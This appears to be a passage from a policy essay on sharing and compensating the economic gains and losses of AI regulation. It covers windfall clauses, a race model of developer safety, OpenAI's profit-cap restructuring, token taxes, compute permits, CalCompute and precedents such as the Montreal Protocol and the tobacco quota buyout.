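O'Keefe and colleagues respond to several ways a company might try to avoid paying. The clause can count the profits of every subsidiary, so moving profits between them doesn't reduce what the company owes. The company can't lawfully empty its accounts through dividends while it owes the money. If it sells its AI to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit, and it owes a share of that under the clause.

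That last answer works for a flat rate but not for the proposal's own bands. Suppose a developer sells its technology early, for a profit of $1 trillion. That profit is below the 20% band, so the developer owes only $8.8 billion. The buyer could then earn $2.4 trillion a year and owe nothing. A well-drafted clause would have to bind the buyer too.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* describes the lack of good remedies as the most serious problem in English law. Before the profits arrive, a judge may consider them speculative and award little for a broken promise. A judge may also decline to order the company to keep a promise for which it received nothing. The recipient would be in a stronger position if it gave the company something of value in exchange, or if the company promised it a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to make companies hand over.

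### A model of when developers would sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether developers might want a windfall clause out of self-interest. They started from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of an AI race, in which each developer has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The developer with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

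If the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's care is

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the next developer. The variable e measures how much developers hate losing, from 0 (a rival's win is as good as their own) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as disaster). The winner takes less care when developers hate losing more.

Now suppose every developer promises to donate a share p of the prize. d measures how bad a donation is for them on the same scale, so at d = 0 they value donated money as much as their own. Losing matters less, because some of the prize goes to causes the losers also like, and e shrinks to

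e × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pd)

With a lead of 0.2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the formulas give these results, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

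Even the winner gains, because 34% of a safe prize plus a donation it values is better than a 40% chance of the whole prize. The 10% row is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues' rates would take from a company earning 2% of world output. At that rate the race is only slightly safer, so a clause meant to prevent accidents would have to take much more.

Bova and colleagues also considered developers who sign before they know who is ahead. In their typical two-developer race, both would pledge the whole prize as long as d was no higher than about 0.4. Developers accept a larger d when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. The clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no one waits for others to commit.

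Two kinds of developer would still refuse. A leader so far ahead that it already takes full care would give money away and get no extra safety from the clause. A company that cares only about its own profit has d = 1, since donated money is worth as little to it as a disaster. The formula then leaves e unchanged, so the clause costs the company money without making anyone safer. The encouraging results therefore depend on developers valuing what the donations achieve. If Larks is right that the winner's chief executive would direct the money, the losers might value the donations very little.

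The model also assumes that the winner pays what it owes, that a disaster would hurt every developer equally and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. It shows that a clause could be in developers' interests, but it isn't evidence that real developers would sign one.

### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest real example of a windfall clause dates from March 2019, when OpenAI created a company, controlled by its original nonprofit, to raise money (OpenAI 2019). Returns to investors and employees were capped, and the nonprofit would receive every dollar above the cap, which made the arrangement stricter than the windfall clause in that respect. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get at most $1 billion.

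The company negotiated later caps separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, notes that Altman described them in 2021 as in single digits. Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to 207 times after four years and 619 times after ten.

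Investors then made their funding conditional on a new structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could get it back with 9% interest if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports. Microsoft could block the restructuring, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* says Microsoft agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

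On the other side were a group of critics called Not For Private Gain, Elon Musk, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with OpenAI's first plan and the final result:

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | None to the nonprofit | None to the nonprofit |
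| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2% | About 9–19%, reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None | Appoints directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |

The warrant gives the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI hasn't published how many more.

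The restructuring gave the nonprofit more in ordinary outcomes but, unless the warrant is very generous, took away most of what it would have received from a windfall. The real caps are secret, so this example uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for the total they would have let investors and employees take. If we ignore the warrant and the old 2% stake, the nonprofit does better with 26% of everything than it would have under the caps, as long as total payouts stay below $1.35 trillion. If payouts reach $5 trillion, it gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

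The opposition clearly affected who controls OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's oversight after prompting by the two attorneys general. The order of events supports that, and OpenAI needed their consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced conditions that are mostly about safety and control, and none restores the caps. Her review may also have helped increase the nonprofit's stake, since she hired a financial adviser to check that the deal was fair. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found that important questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent were still unanswered.

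Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued over what he called the theft of a charity. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict at once (Fortune, 2026). The jury answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so no court decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, and no ruling on an appeal had emerged by early December.

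The profit cap lasted six years and produced no known payment. The investors who would have lost from it could withhold billions of dollars, while only two state officials spoke for the intended beneficiary, humanity in general. A windfall clause would be harder to remove if an independent recipient had to agree to any change.

### From a promise to a tax

Governments could take a share of AI's gains even if companies did not volunteer it. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models, which the government would redistribute, and conceded that it was against his economic interest. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. Altman had described a more specific scheme in 2021, under which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market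 value each year.

A token tax and a windfall clause would fall on different people. Suppose a developer has sales of $100 billion and a profit of $10 billion. It owes nothing under the clause, but it owes $3 billion under a 3% tax on revenue, equal to 30% of its profit. If it passes 70% of the tax on to customers, they pay $2.1 billion and shareholders pay $0.9 billion. A developer that makes a loss would still owe the tax.

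A tax of 10 cents per million tokens, rather than a percentage of revenue, would add 0.7% to a price of $15 and 4% to a price of $2.50, so users of cheap models would face the largest percentage increase.

| Measure | Who hands over the money | Who probably ends up poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Developers that sign | Their shareholders at the time of signing |
| Token tax | Every developer selling in the country | Mostly customers, if rivals also pay |
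| Wealth fund that takes shares | Every large company the law covers | Existing shareholders |
| Wealth fund that buys shares | The government | Taxpayers, unless the investments do well |

Under Altman's scheme, a company's existing shareholders would own about 78% of it after ten years. A fund that bought shares at the market price would take nothing from these shareholders, and its purchases might raise the price.

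The closest precedent for a token tax is the digital services tax that several countries charge on the revenue of large internet companies. When Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% and Google added 2% to the price of adverts shown in Britain. Their customers had few good alternatives. AI developers face stronger competition, especially from open-weight models, so they might have to pay more of a token tax themselves.

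Turning a promise into a tax also changes who has reason to fight it. A company that dislikes a windfall clause can decline to sign, but it can avoid a tax only by lobbying, moving or finding an exemption. Business customers who expect higher prices may join the opposition, and foreign governments can become involved. Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. American technology companies had opposed the tax for years, but Canada probably dropped it because of the threat to its trade.

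O'Keefe and colleagues chose a voluntary promise partly because they thought a global tax was politically infeasible and a national one would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collected it. They would still welcome a well-designed tax. But they list a lower risk of heavy taxation among the advantages for signatories, so a company could sign a clause that will probably never cost it anything and use it to argue against a tax that would. Supporting a tax in principle also commits a developer to little, so backing a particular bill, with a rate and a starting date, would be better evidence that it is willing to pay.

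Larks points out that the clause and corporate tax could together take more than all of a company's additional profit, because the clause counts profit before tax. A company in the 50% band that also faced a 55% corporate tax, and couldn't deduct its payments under the clause, would owe $1.05 on each extra dollar it earned. Measuring profit after tax would fix this.

A tax may be harder to introduce than a company's promise, but easier to keep in place if the proceeds go directly to people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face hundreds of thousands of voters who know what they would lose. OpenAI's profit cap had never paid the public anything, so it had no similar group to defend it.

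## Ways to reduce or compensate the losses

Once a drafter knows who would lose from a rule, they can either change the rule or compensate the losers. Weakening or delaying the rule costs the public little money but gives up some protection. Compensation can leave the protection intact, but somebody has to pay for it.

| Choice | Who gains most | Cost to the public | Risk reduction given up |
|---|---|---|---|
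| Higher threshold | Smaller developers and universities | Almost no money | Any danger from models between the old and new thresholds |
| Exemption | The group or place it covers | Checking who qualifies | Little, unless others can use the exemption as a loophole |
| Phase-in | Owners of existing chips and buildings | Almost no money | Everything the rule would have prevented before it started |
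| Guaranteed end date | Investors and suppliers | Almost no money | Everything after that date, if the danger remains |
| Payment | Whoever qualifies for it | The sum paid, through taxes or prices | None, if the rule stays the same |
| Access to computing or models | Researchers and poorer countries | The price of the computing | Some, if recipients misuse what they get |

### Narrower, later and shorter rules

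In September 2025, California's legislators raised the yearly revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The bill analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), includes an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They argued that small companies can also build risky models, citing China's DeepSeek. The trade groups represent large companies that would have to obey the rule while smaller rivals did not, so they had a commercial reason to want it to cover more companies.

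The amendment gave up less protection than they implied, because a developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish a shorter transparency report if it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Training such a model costs about $140 million, which few companies of that size can afford, though a start-up with rich investors might.

Exemptions work best when the drafter can name the losers. Exempting the data centre in Jay, for example, would probably have saved Maine's moratorium. Exemptions by purpose are harder to enforce, because a data centre built for medical research can also train a general-purpose model.

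A phase-in protects money that people have already spent. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and loses value evenly. If a rule makes the chip useless the day after its owner buys it, the owner loses $30,000. If the same rule starts two years later, the owner loses $18,000. But several generations of AI models could appear in those two years, and developers would have a reason to rush their largest training runs before the deadline.

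A believable promise to lift the restrictions on a set date would save investors far more than a shorter pause would, because nearly all the lost revenue in McCluskey's model came after the pause was over. But the public would lose a lot of protection if researchers hadn't made the models safe by that date. The rule could instead lapse unless legislators vote to renew it, but investors would then have to guess how legislators will vote.

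### Tradable compute permits

Under cap and trade, which California and the European Union use for greenhouse gases, a government issues a limited number of permits that companies can buy and sell. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a version for AI to save energy and help smaller companies, not to prevent catastrophes. Permits would cover the power that large companies use to run models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think a cap on it would be harsh and would damage research, so a drafter worried about dangerous new models would have to extend the scheme to training.

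A small example shows how permits redistribute money. Two firms each use 100 units of computing a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 to 140. Firm A can save up to 60 units by improving its software, for $1 million each. Saving a unit costs Firm B $4 million. Permits trade at $3 million each.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 70 units each | −$30 million | −$120 million | $0 | −$150 million |
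| 70 free permits each, with trading | +$30 million | −$90 million | $0 | −$60 million |
| Auction of all 140 permits | −$180 million | −$300 million | +$420 million | −$60 million |

With free permits, Firm A saves 60 units of computing for $60 million and sells 30 spare permits for $90 million. It gains $30 million, whereas it would lose under a fixed limit. Firm B still loses, but less than under the fixed limit. In the auction, the firms save the same amount of computing at the same cost, but they also pay the government $420 million for the permits. The government can spend that money on the public or on other people who lose from the rule.

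Firm B could gain from free permits too if it raised its prices. An extra $100 million from customers would turn its $90 million loss into a $10 million profit. European electricity companies did something similar in the 2000s, when they received carbon permits for free and charged customers as if they had bought them.

Bornstein and Bedi reach a similar result with a general model. A company in their model uses

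x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units of computing. Here a is the cost of a unit, b is the price of a permit, and k describes how quickly extra computing reduces a model's errors. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units when permits don't exist (b = 0) and 5 when they cost 0.03. The number of free permits isn't in the formula, so it affects the company's wealth but not its use of computing. In this case, a company that gets free permits for more than about 6.7 units, two thirds of what it used before, ends up better off than it was without the scheme.

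The proposed method of handing out permits undermines this result. It would multiply the computing each company uses by a benchmark for power per operation, then adjust for circumstances such as clean energy. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would get enough permits for whatever it used, so it would never have to buy one and the scheme wouldn't discourage it from using more. Basing the permits on past use, as the EU does, only delays the problem, but fixing the total number of permits would solve it.

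Small companies might not gain much either. Power per operation depends heavily on the chip, and the richest companies usually have the newest chips. Bornstein and Bedi chose to give permits away because they feared companies would move abroad to avoid paying for them. An auction would raise money for the public but make such moves more likely.

Permits also work better for pollution than for dangerous AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the danger from training may depend on the size of the largest run. If Firm B bought all 140 permits, it could train a bigger model than before the cap. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years, which could make a single run even larger. A permit scheme for training would need a separate limit on each run.

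### CalCompute

Governments can compensate researchers and start-ups with public computing instead of cash. SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud for people who couldn't afford enough computing. R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (August 2024), said CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist. The eight groups that signed the letter had larger objections to the bill, so a firmer commitment to build CalCompute might not have changed their position.

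SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute, which the text of the law on Counsel Stack describes as a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and train its users. But the law only sets up a 14-member consortium to write a framework by 1 January 2027, and only if legislators provide the money. The state agency responsible estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, enough to rent about 140 H100 chips for a year. Nobody had estimated the cost of running CalCompute itself.

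The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed a consortium with the agency's approval. Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding* is an appeal for private donations to write the report. By December 2026, California had a group working on a plan but no public cloud. New York has a $400 million university consortium, Empire AI, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for CalCompute.

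In November the agency recommended paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million, far too little for a large cluster. The surcharge would also make independent verification more expensive, which could discourage developers from seeking it when the law doesn't require it.

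CalCompute would mainly help universities, non-profits and community groups, which SB 53 barely burdens, and would do little for the large developers that have to obey the law. It would be better compensation for a compute cap that stopped academic projects, if the public cluster were allowed to exceed the cap under supervision. It would be poor compensation for a ban on open-weight models, since a researcher with plenty of chips still needs a model to study. The November report gives CalCompute a different purpose, letting independent researchers test advanced models, which would give the public some extra safety for its money.

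### Countries that accept limits

Belfield proposes combining the Secure Chips Agreement, which would reserve advanced chips for countries with certified AI regulation, with an international AI agency. Like its nuclear counterpart, the agency would inspect countries, promote research and access to the technology, and help share its benefits.

Whether this compensates a country depends on what it would have had without the agreement. If it would have bought 50,000 chips on the open market and can now buy the same number only after admitting inspectors, its only gain is protection from whatever accidents the agreement prevents. To be compensated, it would need cheaper chips, free use of models or money. Giving it access to models is safer for everyone else than supplying chips, because the supplier can withdraw access if the country breaks the agreement.

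The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that compensating countries for the cost of a treaty can work. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

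By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund and it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries and reports that 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals have been phased out, weighted by the damage each does. Approved funding comes to about $8,800 per tonne. Most of the money went to the countries with the most to change; those that used very little of the chemicals were approved for only $350 million. Every country has ratified the treaty, and MOPAN, a group of governments that assesses international organisations, reports that the ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 state by about 2050 if countries keep their commitments.

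Besides the money, poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The fund's results therefore don't show what payment alone would have achieved. Donors renew the fund every three years, so neither side had to trust the other to keep a decades-long commitment. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts the 2021–2023 round at $540 million.

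An AI agreement would be harder to pay for. Engineers could estimate the price of converting a factory, and the new refrigerators worked as well as the old ones. Nobody sells a substitute for a frontier model that a country has agreed not to build. The sums are also larger. If a cap cost Taiwan income equal to a quarter of TSMC's 2025 AI revenue, one year's loss would be about $5.5 billion, more than the fund has paid out since 1991.

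The countries that would benefit most from sharing are mostly not the ones that would lose most from restrictions. Cheap medical AI could help Kenya a great deal, and Kenya has no frontier developer or chip industry to restrict. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can already afford AI and would want their lost export income replaced.

### The tobacco buyout

From the 1930s the United States limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which kept the price high. Each farm had a quota in pounds, which its owner could rent to other growers. When Congress ended the system in 2004, it paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound, in ten yearly instalments.

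The payments came to about $9.6 billion. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Long-Lived Tobacco Program To End* expected about 437,000 quota owners and 57,000 growers to receive them, with most growers also being paid as quota owners. *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (Brown, 2013) explains that many recipients no longer farmed, since non-growers owned around two thirds of the quotas for flue-cured tobacco, one of the main types.

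Cigarette makers and importers had to fund the buyout. In 2005 their payments equalled about 5 cents a pack, and Brown thinks the companies probably passed most of this on to smokers. If they passed on all of it, someone who smoked a pack a day paid about $18 that year.

The buyout ended the quotas smoothly and didn't require recipients to stop growing tobacco. Anyone could now grow as much as they liked. Many small growers left anyway. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, found that the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half within a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Support for Tobacco and the 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) reports that the number fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 3,000 in 2022. In recent years output has averaged 47% of its 2004 level. Higher cigarette taxes and smoking bans also reduced demand, so the buyout doesn't explain the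 whole decline.

Two bills from 2003 would have paid tobacco growers and quota owners more per pound than the final buyout did, at a total cost of roughly $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The Senate combined the buyout with new powers for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco products. But the final law kept the payments and dropped the FDA's powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* records. Congress didn't grant those powers until 2009. Supporters of an AI rule who offer compensation could also end up with the compensation and no rule, unless the law makes each depend on the other.

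### Pricing profits that nobody has earned

Congress could count pounds of quota, and owners already knew what a pound rented for, but most of what an AI developer would lose is profit it hopes to make. If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of earning $1 trillion, it will ask for $100 billion. An official who thinks the chance is 1% will offer $10 billion, and no one can check who is right. If five developers each claim a 50% chance of winning the same $1 trillion market, their claims add up to $2.5 trillion, so some must be too high.

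Share prices offer a less biased estimate of the losses, but they would rise if investors expected compensation, and investors could profit by guessing that the government would be generous. Compensation would also be extremely expensive. McCluskey's estimates for a two-year halt imply that share values would immediately fall by $20 trillion, about 2,000 times the cost of the tobacco buyout and nearly three years of US federal spending.

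Full compensation is therefore realistic only for smaller losses that officials can measure. A state could afford to replace the wages of 800 builders who lost work to a moratorium, which came to $64 million in an earlier example. It couldn't repay Nvidia's shareholders, but they can spread their risk by owning shares in many industries, which a builder in a small town can't easily do. Patients who wait longer for a cure are the hardest to compensate, because nobody knows who they are and money is a poor substitute for treatment.

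### Why paying can backfire

If companies expect compensation, they have a reason to acquire more of whatever qualifies for it. Suppose developers expect the government to buy back any chips above a future cap for the $30,000 each originally cost. A company could buy a chip now, use it for two years and then get all its money back. It would therefore buy more chips, so the expected buyback would speed up the race that the cap was meant to slow. Free permits based on past use create a similar incentive. If each unit of computing used in the base year earned 0.7 of a permit every year afterwards, and permits cost $3 million each, using one more unit in the base year would earn a company permits worth $2.1 million a year.

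Tobacco growers also changed their behaviour before they were paid. ScienceBlog's *Tobacco farmers a model for deregulation?* describes a University of Illinois study of Kentucky, where productivity dropped once farmers expected the buyout, much as a homeowner who has agreed to sell might cancel a new kitchen. Productivity then rose by 44% over the ten years of the study, as the number of farms fell from just over 40,000 to just over 8,500.

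When Congress bought out tobacco quotas in 2004, it based owners' payments on what they had held in 2002, which prevented a rush to acquire quotas before the buyout. The same approach would work less well for AI. If a developer's stock of chips doubles every year, payments based on its stock two years ago would cover only a quarter of what it has now, and a company founded last year would get nothing.

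Losers also have to believe that they will be paid. California's legislators promised a public cloud one year and left it out of the budget the next. The tobacco payments came from a dedicated charge on manufacturers, but in November 2013 Brown reported that the White House budget office still planned to cut the last instalment by up to 7.2%, or more than $68 million. Congressional staff expected to reverse the cut.

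Until then, investors had trusted the payments almost as much as government bonds. By 2012 recipients had sold about a third of the payments to financial companies. Someone owed $9,000 over nine years could sell the payments for $7,470, which implies an interest rate of only about 4%. A dedicated source of money and a fixed schedule can evidently make a promise believable.

Paying everything at the start would remove the losers' doubts, but they could still lobby to undo the rule after being paid. In 2004 Congress barred tobacco from the main federal fund for farm support, but a farm bill before Congress in 2026 would make it eligible again. Instalments that stop if a company breaks the rule, or if legislators repeal it, would give recipients a reason to support the rule for as long as the payments last.
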